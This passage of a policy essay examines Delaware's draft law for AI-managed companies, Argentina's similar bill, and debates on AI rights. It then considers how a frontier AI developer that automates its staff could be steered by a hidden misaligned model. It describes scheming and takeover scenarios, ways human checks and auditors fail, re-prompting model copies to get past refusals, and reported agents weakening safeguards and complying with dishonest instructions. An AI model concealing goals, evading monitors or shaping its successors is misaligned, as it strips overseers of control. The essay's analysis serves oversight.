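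Delaware cannot waive federal rules that require a human. An AIC must hold a minimum amount of cash or short-term securities, which in practice means an account at a bank or broker. A bank would ask for the name of an individual in control. Because the AIC's manager is software, the owner would probably name the representative, and the bank would learn little about who made the decisions.

### No duty to review the AI's decisions

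No clause requires a human to approve the agent's decisions or check them afterwards. The owner may inspect any of the AIC's records but is not required to. An applicant must show the committee a sufficient plan to monitor and end the test, and the committee could make human review a condition of approval. It could also accept a plan in which other software did the monitoring.

The owner owes the AIC fiduciary duties of loyalty and care, and a court might decide that the duty of care includes some supervision. That duty seems hard to enforce, because under section 81-702 only the owner, as the AIC's member, may sue in its name, so a careless owner would have to sue itself. A later owner or a court-appointed receiver might bring the claim, but probably only after the business had changed owners or failed. The draft lists no fiduciary duties for the AI manager, although courts might borrow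 some from general agency law.

Liability gives the owner some reason to look at the records. The owner is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft counts a violation as wilful even if the offender only should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The owner is also liable if it causes or allows business that it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. A court could well hold that an owner should have known what was in records it was free to read. But an owner that left the AI alone could argue that it had not "used" the company for anything. A passive owner might therefore be safer than an attentive one if the AI broke the law while keeping to the stated purpose.

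The draft's requirement for an AI manager is much stricter. If an AIC loses its manager, the owner must run the business itself and designate a new AI agent within 30 days. A court may dissolve an AIC that has gone 30 days without an AI agent. An owner that came to distrust AI managers could not simply put a human in charge permanently.

The member can still dissolve the AIC at any time and change the agent's abilities and training. Every applicant must swear that it can terminate the agent, though it doesn't have to demonstrate this. The Secretary of State can also suspend a test and order the AIC's dissolution on reasonable grounds to believe that the owner is breaking the law or harming the state's residents. A human who controlled the owner would have more power over the AI than most intermediaries in earlier cases had over their employers, but little obligation to check whether that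 power was needed.

### A broken supply contract

Suppose the Delaware company from the earlier examples owns an AIC called Larch Valves AIC. Before making a deal, Larch has to disclose who owns it, when the test will end, where to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse it. Larch's AI agent agrees to supply a boilermaker with 10,000 valves for $400,000, but then gets a better offer and sells the valves to somebody else. The boilermaker buys replacements for $550,000 and sues Larch for the extra $150,000.

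No human at Larch or its owner has had to act so far. The boilermaker's lawyer sues in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and delivers the papers to the registered agent, whose staff forward them to Larch and the member representative. The representative may first learn of the contract from these papers.

The AI can choose a lawyer and direct the defence. In an ordinary company, where an AI holds no office, a careful lawyer would look for a human with authority to confirm the AI's instructions. Larch's lawyer would have less reason to, because the law would make the AI the manager. But if the boilermaker owed Larch money for an earlier order, the AI could not sue for it without the owner.

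The draft also makes it easier to establish what Larch knew. It presumes that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training, and that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. A Delaware judge could therefore start with the AI's own knowledge, whereas the judges in the Singapore cryptocurrency case had to consider a programmer's knowledge because the trading programs had none.

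These presumptions matter little in a simple contract case, since a seller who fails to deliver normally owes damages whatever it intended. They would help more if the boilermaker alleged fraud, but the agent's intent to sell the valves elsewhere does not prove that it already planned to do so when it signed the contract. The presumptions also do not extend to the owner, which may truthfully say it knew nothing.

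Larch pays first. Suppose it has $120,000 in cash, no other assets or debts, and a required minimum capital of $100,000. The owner must keep Larch adequately capitalised, which means, among other things, that its assets must exceed its liabilities plus that minimum. With a liability of $150,000, Larch needs more than $250,000 in assets, so the owner must add just over $130,000. The draft lets a creditor enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf, so the boilermaker could collect everything it was owed.

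On this reading, the owner has much less protection from liability than it would with an ordinary LLC. The owner's lawyers would cite another section, under which a member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. But applying that section here would make the creditor's right almost useless, so a court would more likely enforce the duty to add capital.

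The boilermaker would have a good claim against the owner but would still lose out if the owner had no money. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised when they apply, but the continuing duty concerns the AIC's capital, not the owner's, so the owner might have since paid out its own funds. The people behind the owner would generally pay nothing unless they had done something wrong themselves.

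### An owner that is also under an AI's control

Any Delaware LLC can qualify as an AIC's member, and the draft does not require the LLC to have human owners. As worded, the draft would let an LLC without members own an AIC, but only while the LLC survived. An entity that dissolves stops being a member, an AIC without a member also dissolves, and no operating agreement can change that. Bayern's argument would therefore have to succeed under Delaware's LLC law before it could help an AIC. Two LLCs that owned each other would avoid the problem, as would an LLC with one passive human owner.

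The draft bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but it does not obviously prevent an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC.

The application is probably a bigger obstacle than the wording. The applicant must name a human contact, disclose the legal history of its key personnel and swear to a list of commitments, and it cannot appeal if the committee refuses. Founders could still satisfy the committee and then leave. An AIC must amend its certificate when its member changes, but no clause requires it to report a change in who controls that member. The committee could add such a rule. Otherwise, the same AI could manage the AIC and, through the LLC's operating agreement, make decisions for the owner that was supposed to supervise it.

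### Confidential records and an unfinished bill

The trial would produce an unusually complete account of how an AI runs a business. Participants must keep their business records, including everything the AI receives as input or creates as output, for at least two years after the test. The Secretary of State can demand to see these records.

The public mostly could not see the records that participants submit to the sandbox authorities, because they would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, singles out this exemption as raising questions about accountability. The boilermaker could still get Larch's own records through its lawsuit, but another customer wondering whether Larch often broke its contracts could not ask the state to see earlier complaints. The authorities may share records with other regulators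 and grand juries, but the bank regulator's slow response to the complaints at Wells Fargo is a reason not to rely on officials alone. The committee must publish a report on the trial no later than six months after the last test ends.

The draft is still far from becoming law. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it in the General Assembly, the state's legislature. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, wrote in December that it had cleared a legislative subcommittee. Both can be true, because a subcommittee may consider a draft before its formal introduction. The bill would need three-fifths of the members of each house, since it imposes a tax and fees. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's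 governor in October for documents about the draft.

### Argentina's non-human corporation

Milei submitted the Argentine bill in May, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). AI agents or robots would run the new type of company, which could sign contracts and hold assets without any shareholders. The bill goes further on ownership than Delaware's draft, under which an AIC dissolves if it has no members.

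Even the most autonomous type of company under Argentina's bill, a blockchain organisation modelled on a DAO, would need humans in two roles, according to legal analyses cited in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). A human legal representative must carry out any act that requires a person's signature. A human promoter, who helps to set the company up, has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

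If Larch were Argentine, its AI could presumably sign the supply contract alone, and the representative would be needed only where the law required a human signature. Whether the promoter would owe the boilermaker anything depends on what "at formation" covers. If it means only the debts of setting up the company, the promoter would owe nothing for valves that Larch sold a year later. If it includes later debts, the promoter could lose their savings and would have a much stronger reason to watch the AI than a member representative in Delaware has. But a founder could deliberately hire a promoter with no savings, who would have little to lose.

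Stanciuc reported in early July that the government had sent the bill to Congress, and in December Markovic still described it as a proposal.

### The case for giving AI a legal form

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that banning AI-run businesses would not work because they would move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They add that an AIC would at least have a registered name and some capital, so people it harmed would know whom to sue, and that testing the AIC would show legislators how such companies behave.

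Both authors have an interest in the project. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that sells AI for legal and compliance work and leads the partnership developing the AIC framework. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits applicants. Delaware earns much of its revenue from registering companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", although the draft reserves such lawsuits to the member.

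Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's argument is strongest for businesses that want to follow the law. A founder who wants to hide an AI's role can use an ordinary LLC, which doesn't need a committee, minimum capital or a label in its name. The AIC would therefore mostly attract the companies that need the least supervision, rather than the ones they expect to go offshore. It could still be useful, because honest companies also break contracts and cause accidents.

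Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make a more ambitious argument for giving AIs some legal rights. *AI rights for human safety* starts from the likelihood that some advanced AIs will have goals that humans do not want. An AI without rights can lose everything whenever people choose to switch it off, so it may do best by acting against them first. People who expect this have reason to strike before it does. If the AI could own property and enforce contracts, both sides could gain more from continued trade than from conflict.

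An AIC would barely test this theory. Its profits belong to the member, only the member can sue to enforce its contracts, and the member can dissolve it at any time, so an AI with its own goals would gain nothing for itself by keeping its side of a bargain. Property rights held by the AI itself might give it a reason to do so, but they would also make it harder for people to take back control. The theory also depends on the AI valuing future trade more than whatever it could seize.

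Salib and Goldstein have also proposed something closer to the AIC, with the law professor Yonathan Arbel. The "A-corp" in *How to Count AIs* (2026) is a company that AIs run and humans ultimately own. Someone harmed by an AI agent can't easily tell what to blame, because one agent may consist of many models, copies and subagents. The victim could instead sue the A-corp, whose registration would lead to a human owner. Under Delaware's draft, a victim would be less sure of finding a human owner, because an AIC's owner is another entity and the draft does not require anyone to trace ownership back to a human.

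### Hoel and Aguirre's case for human control

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) rejects both personhood for AI and companies that AIs run alone, which it calls machine corporations, or M-corps. It names Delaware's proposal as a way for an AI to acquire corporate rights in practice. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

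Markovic summarises their concern about deterrence, which is that an M-corp can break a rule whenever the expected profit is higher than the expected fine. An illegal shortcut that earns $1 million and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million fine is profitable on average, because the expected fine is only $500,000. A human executive also has to consider prison. Executives are seldom prosecuted in practice, so the difference may be smaller than it sounds, but the fall in Nevada's foreclosure filings suggests that a credible threat of prison can change what companies do.

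Prosecutors would also have trouble proving what an M-corp intended. The evidence might be in millions or billions of documents recording the AI's reasoning, some of it perhaps in a form people cannot read. Delaware's presumption of intent would spare a plaintiff much of this search in a civil case. It would help prosecutors less, because criminal courts limit how far a law can presume intent.

In Hoel and Aguirre's most worrying scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group challenges them in court, moves the company's assets to sister companies and founds new ones. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes a calmer view of AI-run corporations because governments create corporations and can dissolve them. Governments can dissolve companies one at a time, but this does not delete the software,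 which may already be running a successor. Delaware's trial guards against this by requiring committee approval for each AIC and a separate application for each innovation, but the Marshall Islands need not impose any such limit.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that an AI running a company would inherit the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. Companies in the United States do have speech rights, so Hoel's concern is justified there, although the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* describes corporate personhood as "thin" and stopping well short of free speech. An AIC could use those rights only within the purpose the committee had approved.

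Hoel and Aguirre would let a company operate only if a known human really controlled it and answered for its conduct. They also propose a national register that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, and international banking standards that could shut M-corps out of the financial system. Delaware's draft would provide identifiable humans but would not ensure that any of them really controlled the company. The representative may have no authority over the agent, and the people who control the member need not appear on the certificate.

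They admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Payment alone cannot be the test, because companies also pay genuine finance chiefs. A law could require that the person be able to see the AI's records and overrule it, and could limit how many companies one person may answer for. A regulator can check these things more easily than whether someone exercised independent judgement. Such rules would have stopped the Sark director, but they would not stop someone who answers for one company and has full access to its records but never reads them.

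### Personhood bans and AB 316

The state bans on AI personhood would probably do little to stop either an AIC or Bayern's LLC. Idaho passed the first in 2022 and Utah followed in 2024, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Both laws were mainly meant to reserve personhood for human beings, and Utah's also excludes plants and the weather. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) describes both as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals, nature and AI.

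A ban meant to protect human beings could nevertheless weaken the case of someone harmed by an AIC. Delaware's draft counts the AI agent as a "person" when it refers to the manager, and treats the agent as able to know facts and intend acts. These rules mainly help people who sue AICs. But if someone sued an AIC in Idaho under Delaware law, the court might have to decide whether Idaho's statute allowed it to follow them.

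California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, takes a different approach. Markovic explains that it bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an AI-directed company's software injured someone, neither the company nor the developer could use that defense.

AB 316 does not require anyone to supervise an AI, and the victim still has to show that the defendant was legally responsible for the harm. The owner of an AIC would rely on its legal separation from the company, not on the AI's autonomy, so AB 316 would probably not weaken that protection. The law might also not apply to a paid representative who had never developed, modified or used the AI.

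## An AI developer that automates its own staff

California's AB 316 stops an AI developer from blaming its software for harm it causes. The leading developers are handing more and more of their own work to their models, so an AI could come to direct one of these companies without anyone deciding that it should.

Suppose a frontier developer uses its latest model for most of its research, programming and office work. The model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it conceals this. It holds no office, but it ranks the research projects, drafts the budget and writes the strategy papers, and after some months the company's decisions mostly serve the model's goals. The company can own a data centre, sue a critic and sign a contract with the Pentagon, none of which the model could do on its own. It also has billions of dollars and lobbyists in Washington. Because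 the company trains the next model, an AI that directed it could shape its own successor. No developer is known to be in this position.

### Acts that still need people

The model could not do without people altogether, because several of the company's most useful powers depend on a named human.

| Act | Who has to take part | What that person would mostly see |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers, share issues and other board matters | Directors, who must be human | Papers that management or the model wrote |
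| Accounts, if the company is listed | The chief executive and finance chief, who certify them | Ledgers and reports on internal controls |
| Classified government work | Managers and security officers with personal clearances | The contract, the staff list and security reports |
| Lobbying | Lobbyists and whoever signs the company's reports | Meetings, topics and spending |
| Safety promises to the White House | Internal and outside auditors | Test results and, if the company allows it, the models' logs |

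Classified work involves the strictest checks on individuals. The US government clears a company for such work only if its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats hold personal security clearances, which an AI cannot get. But the rules define an insider as one of the contractor's cleared personnel, so the insider-threat official would be looking for disloyal employees rather than a disloyal model. A human contracting officer has to sign the contract for the government, but that officer checks the price and the terms and has no particular reason to ask who at the company thought of bidding.

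Lobbying may need fewer people than it seems to. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies with in-house lobbyists file quarterly reports that list the lobbyists, the issues and the approximate spending, but not who chose the company's aims. The act defines a lobbyist as an individual who makes more than one contact with officials and spends at least 20% of their working time for the client on lobbying over three months. If a model does the research and drafts the amendments, the company's employees may all stay below 20%, and a company with no one who meets the definition does not have to register. Automation could therefore increase a company's lobbying while making it less visible.

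### How much of the work the models do

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

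People still make the largest decisions. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. But by mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. A researcher who spent an hour a day checking an average share of this work would have less than two and a half minutes for each hour of agent running time. Much of that running time may produce nothing that needs checking, but the researcher would still have to take most of the work on trust.

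Anthropic's figures are similar. Its essay *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic expects people to move from writing code to reviewing it, and warns that review will become the bottleneck if they cannot keep up. Claude is weakest at choosing goals, though it is improving. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong approach and asked models what to do next. Its best model suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test covered only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it does not show that Claude has better judgement in general.

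METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to see how AI had affected the pace of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.

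Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' own work must have sped up if the pace of AI progress has doubled. A model's capabilities depend on both computing power and methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times. After allowing for discoveries getting harder, Cotra estimates a speedup of roughly ten times today. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

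These numbers are uncertain, and Anthropic thought an earlier staff estimate of four times was too high. But if Cotra is right, each researcher now does about ten days' work in a day, and the person responsible for that work has about a tenth of the time to notice anything odd about it.

The developers haven't replaced their staff so far. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI researchers' recorded contributions to safety work rose 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires. But it also reports that when OpenAI researchers were asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could overrule the board because the company was worthless without them, and a workforce that values its agents this highly has less of that power.

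### What a company loses when it needs fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this could matter far beyond one company. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. An AI workforce that obeys one person would remove that limit. The paper is mainly about human power-seekers, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI developer. A chief executive who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her, without any human employee knowing. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which would eventually run military systems.

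A misaligned model could take the chief executive's place in this argument. It would aim for successors that share its goals, and it would benefit just as much from the absence of human researchers. Davidson and colleagues mention such models only briefly, as systems that might help someone stage a coup and later seize power themselves. The model's position is weaker than a chief executive's in one respect, because people obey chief executives for their office, whereas the model must persuade people or act without their knowledge. This disadvantage shrinks as AI takes over more of the work, since there are fewer people to persuade or hide its actions from.

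*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone intends harm. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can gradually stop serving those interests without anyone planning it, and people will have less power to correct them. For a company, this means that employees restrain management by being necessary, even if no one ever refuses an order. A board has to explain its decisions to researchers it wants to keep, but not to the models that could replace them.

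Automation also reduces contact between the remaining employees. OpenAI's September post reports that researchers ask each other for technical help less often, and that one team has stopped holding its help sessions. One Anthropic employee said that small favours between colleagues create mutual awareness, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". Sutskever and Murati could build a case against Altman because they compared what they had seen, and colleagues who seldom need each other have fewer occasions to do this.

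### When directors may stop checking

Company law might not require anyone to replace these lost checks. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a company that prepares tax returns with software that updates itself when the tax code changes. Today its board might need human specialists to check the updates. If the software became better than the specialists, Fagan argues, directors could probably meet their duties without human verification. They would only have to make sure that the software stayed better, perhaps by confirming that it was up to date. Managers may already rely on subordinates they have good-faith reasons to trust, and Fagan would treat software the same way.

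Fagan also cites a contrary view from the law professor Katja Langenbucher, who holds that a board that delegates decisions to an AI must keep some discretion to overrule it. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a board can keep the power to overrule an AI and never use it.

Fagan's argument works for tax software because the software has no goals of its own, so accuracy is the main concern, and anyone can test it against returns with known answers. The argument is much weaker for a model that advises on strategy. Such a model could be more capable than every human in the company and still serve the wrong goals, and its excellent record would give directors the good-faith reasons for trust that the law requires. A court that adopted Fagan's reasoning for strategic advice would need evidence of the model's loyalty as well as its ability, and there is no established test for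 loyalty.

Other duties may even encourage boards to remove people. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that where the law puts shareholders first, replacing staff with AI to cut costs fits the directors' duty to act in the company's best interests. Employees have very few ways to enforce that duty. The paper is about companies that adopt AI, not those that develop it, but the duties it describes are general. A board that compares the costs will count the salary it saves, but probably not the loss of someone who might have refused a harmful order.

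### How many people it takes to stop a plan

A simple model shows roughly how much the number of people matters. Suppose that a harmful plan needs *n* people, and that each would stop it with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The plan goes ahead only if nobody stops it, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, a plan that needs 100 people succeeds 0.6% of the time, and one that needs five people succeeds 77% of the time. On these assumptions, replacing 95 of the 100 people lowers the chance that someone stops the plan from 99.4% to 23%, even though each of them was unlikely to object.

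The assumption that people act independently is the weak point. The table shows how a plan's chance of success changes when that assumption fails in different ways.

| Assumption | 100 people | 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently has a 5% chance of stopping the plan | 0.6% | 77% |
| Half the time a cover story fools everyone, and otherwise each has a 10% chance | 50% | 80% |
| The company has kept compliant staff, who each have a 2% chance | 13% | 90% |
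| Only one person in five sees enough to object, with a 5% chance | 36% | 95% |

In the second row, the average chance that a given person stops the plan is still 5%, but 100 people who all believe the same false briefing protect the company no better than one. GMAC's signer, his team and the outside lawyers all trusted each other, so adding more signers would not have helped. An AI developer has a similar problem if its staff learn about a model's work mainly from copies of that model, because one hidden flaw can mislead all of the staff. Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether Claude's own work sessions succeeded and to review proposed changes to the code. The code review is useful, since Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

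A company can lose the employees most likely to object without purging them. At Wells Fargo, people who would not cheat missed their targets, and many left or lost their jobs. A model that helped to hire and assess staff could favour agreeable people without anyone noticing a pattern. It would not have to replace many employees. If five in a hundred would certainly object and the other 95 never would, the average chance of objecting is again 5%, but replacing those five removes the whole risk to the plan.

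The last row describes Arup, where the employee who paid the fraudsters did not know anything was wrong. It also describes ordinary work at a large company, where an engineer may improve one part of a training program without knowing what the whole program is for.

*p* is itself the product of the chances that a person notices a plan, that they then object, and that the objection succeeds. If these chances are 50%, 40% and 25%, *p* is 5%. At Wells Fargo many employees noticed and many objected, but hardly any objection succeeded, because the complaints went to managers who wanted the sales. Thousands of potential objectors gave little protection because nearly all of them depended on the same few people.

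People can also influence each other for the better. At OpenAI in 2023, each signature on the staff's letter made it safer for the next person to sign, and almost the entire company signed within a day. The model that assumes people decide independently would have badly underestimated how many would sign. However, that kind of cascade needs a large group, and five people are too few to protect each other by their numbers.

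### Whether AI workers would refuse

The calculation so far assumes that the AI workers who replace people never object. If they refused harmful orders as often as people do, automation would not weaken the check.

Köbis and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models respond to dishonest instructions in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a series of experiments published in *Nature*. In one task, participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them, and higher numbers earned them more money. Some agents were people and others were language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, only about 25% to 40% of the human agents complied, while the models usually did. A second task, about declaring income for tax, gave similar results. Explicitly telling the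 models not to misreport in the task at hand reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it, and general reminders about ethics helped less.

The experiments also showed how people behave when they can avoid giving a dishonest order. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Wells Fargo's managers used sales targets in much the same way, setting a goal instead of giving a dishonest order.

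The human agents did not risk their jobs by refusing, and the stakes were small. Employees with a mortgage to pay would presumably refuse less often than the 60% to 75% in the experiments. The models are also more than two years old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence of how today's models behave. Newer models can object strongly. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it found that the model would sometimes report apparent fraud to the authorities or the press if it had email access and was told to act boldly. But newer agents have also undermined their supervisors. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

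A high refusal rate would still protect a company less if its workers were copies of one model. The copies may have much the same training and blind spots, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade most of them. They see different documents and their answers vary somewhat, but an AI director can exploit that variation too. If one copy refuses a task, the director can reword the request and give it to another, and only one has to agree. By contrast, a human employee who refuses remembers the order and may tell somebody.

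Refusals by AI workers would therefore help most if they all went into a record that people could read and the directing model could not change. Using models from different developers would also help, because they would be less likely to share the same flaw. Davidson and colleagues recommend training the AI systems that do research to refuse to build in secret loyalties or get around security. That could work well against a corrupt chief executive, but against a misaligned model it depends on the other models not having the same hidden goals, and the developer would not know whether they did.

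### A few people in the right places

Five people might be enough to replace the hundred potential objectors. Under the simple model, they would give as much protection if each had a 64% chance of stopping a harmful plan. A director who reads summaries would probably struggle to achieve that, but it might be realistic for someone whose full-time job is to find and stop such plans, with access to the models' logs and the authority to act.

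The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026, is supposed to create such jobs. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to four layers of oversight, covering internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with standards for internal controls and board reviews to follow in January.

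The accord is not binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering giving it legal force. Unless it does, a developer needs an auditor only because it has promised to have one, and could dismiss the auditor without breaking the law. Because the developer pays the auditor, the auditor could also lose the client by objecting.

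An outside examiner can evidently disagree with an AI company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra reports that Anthropic later told investors it "may imminently meet" a related threshold, for dramatically accelerated progress.

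However, readers could not judge most of the reasoning for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a reasonable concern. The redactions did not mislead METR, which had seen the evidence and could tell readers that it was missing. A larger difficulty is that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. The company's own data may be good enough for measuring the pace of research, as METR was doing. But an auditor looking for a model that secretly steered the company would have to collect logs directly, because that model might have prepared the company's data.

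People inside a developer can still stop its models. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's managers had strong evidence and the authority to act, and the company had been publicly embarrassed. They would have much less evidence if a model only gave them slightly biased advice.

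Even if an order to stop is effective, most of the work may continue on other models. When OpenAI imposed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to models of that class for this kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power Astra had lost. That may have been harmless, since the restrictions concerned Astra's possible ability to carry out cyberattacks. But if the concern had been a hidden goal shared by several models, the company would have moved computing power from Astra to other models that might have the same goal.

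A senior position is not enough to slow the company down either. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the weekend when OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Few people are better placed to judge the danger. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing more of its research without help than in March, and researchers were using far more of them than in September. Pachocki was not trying to halt the company alone, and a slowdown by one developer might only help its rivals. Still, a senior person who sees a problem may need several competitors to agree before acting on it.

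### An AI that gives good advice

A misaligned model may never have to deceive anyone about a particular decision. Suppose it recommends building a data centre, opposing a state bill and moving researchers from one project to another. The data centre is profitable, the bill fails and the new project produces a better model. The directors would be foolish to ignore its advice, and over time they may stop asking for a second opinion. Employees then have no harmful act to stop, and even a hundred honest and attentive ones would see only a company that was doing well.

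Following the model's advice would do harm only if its goals diverged from the company's. In the scenario they do, perhaps not until the model recommends something that looks as sensible as all its earlier advice, such as giving it more control over the training of its successor. A director who approved this would be relying on the model's long record of success. That record would be evidence that the model was capable, but not that it was loyal, because a disloyal model waiting for such an opportunity would have the same record.

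People can guard against this only by judging the company's direction as well as its individual decisions. The board could decide in advance which powers the model may never receive, however good the argument. It could also have people who get their information from other sources prepare some major decisions without the model. This would cost money and probably produce worse decisions for a while, so a competitor that trusted its model completely might outperform the company.

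It also requires people who still understand the work. OpenAI's researchers now use agents throughout the day, and one Anthropic researcher had not personally written any code for about five months. Another told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".
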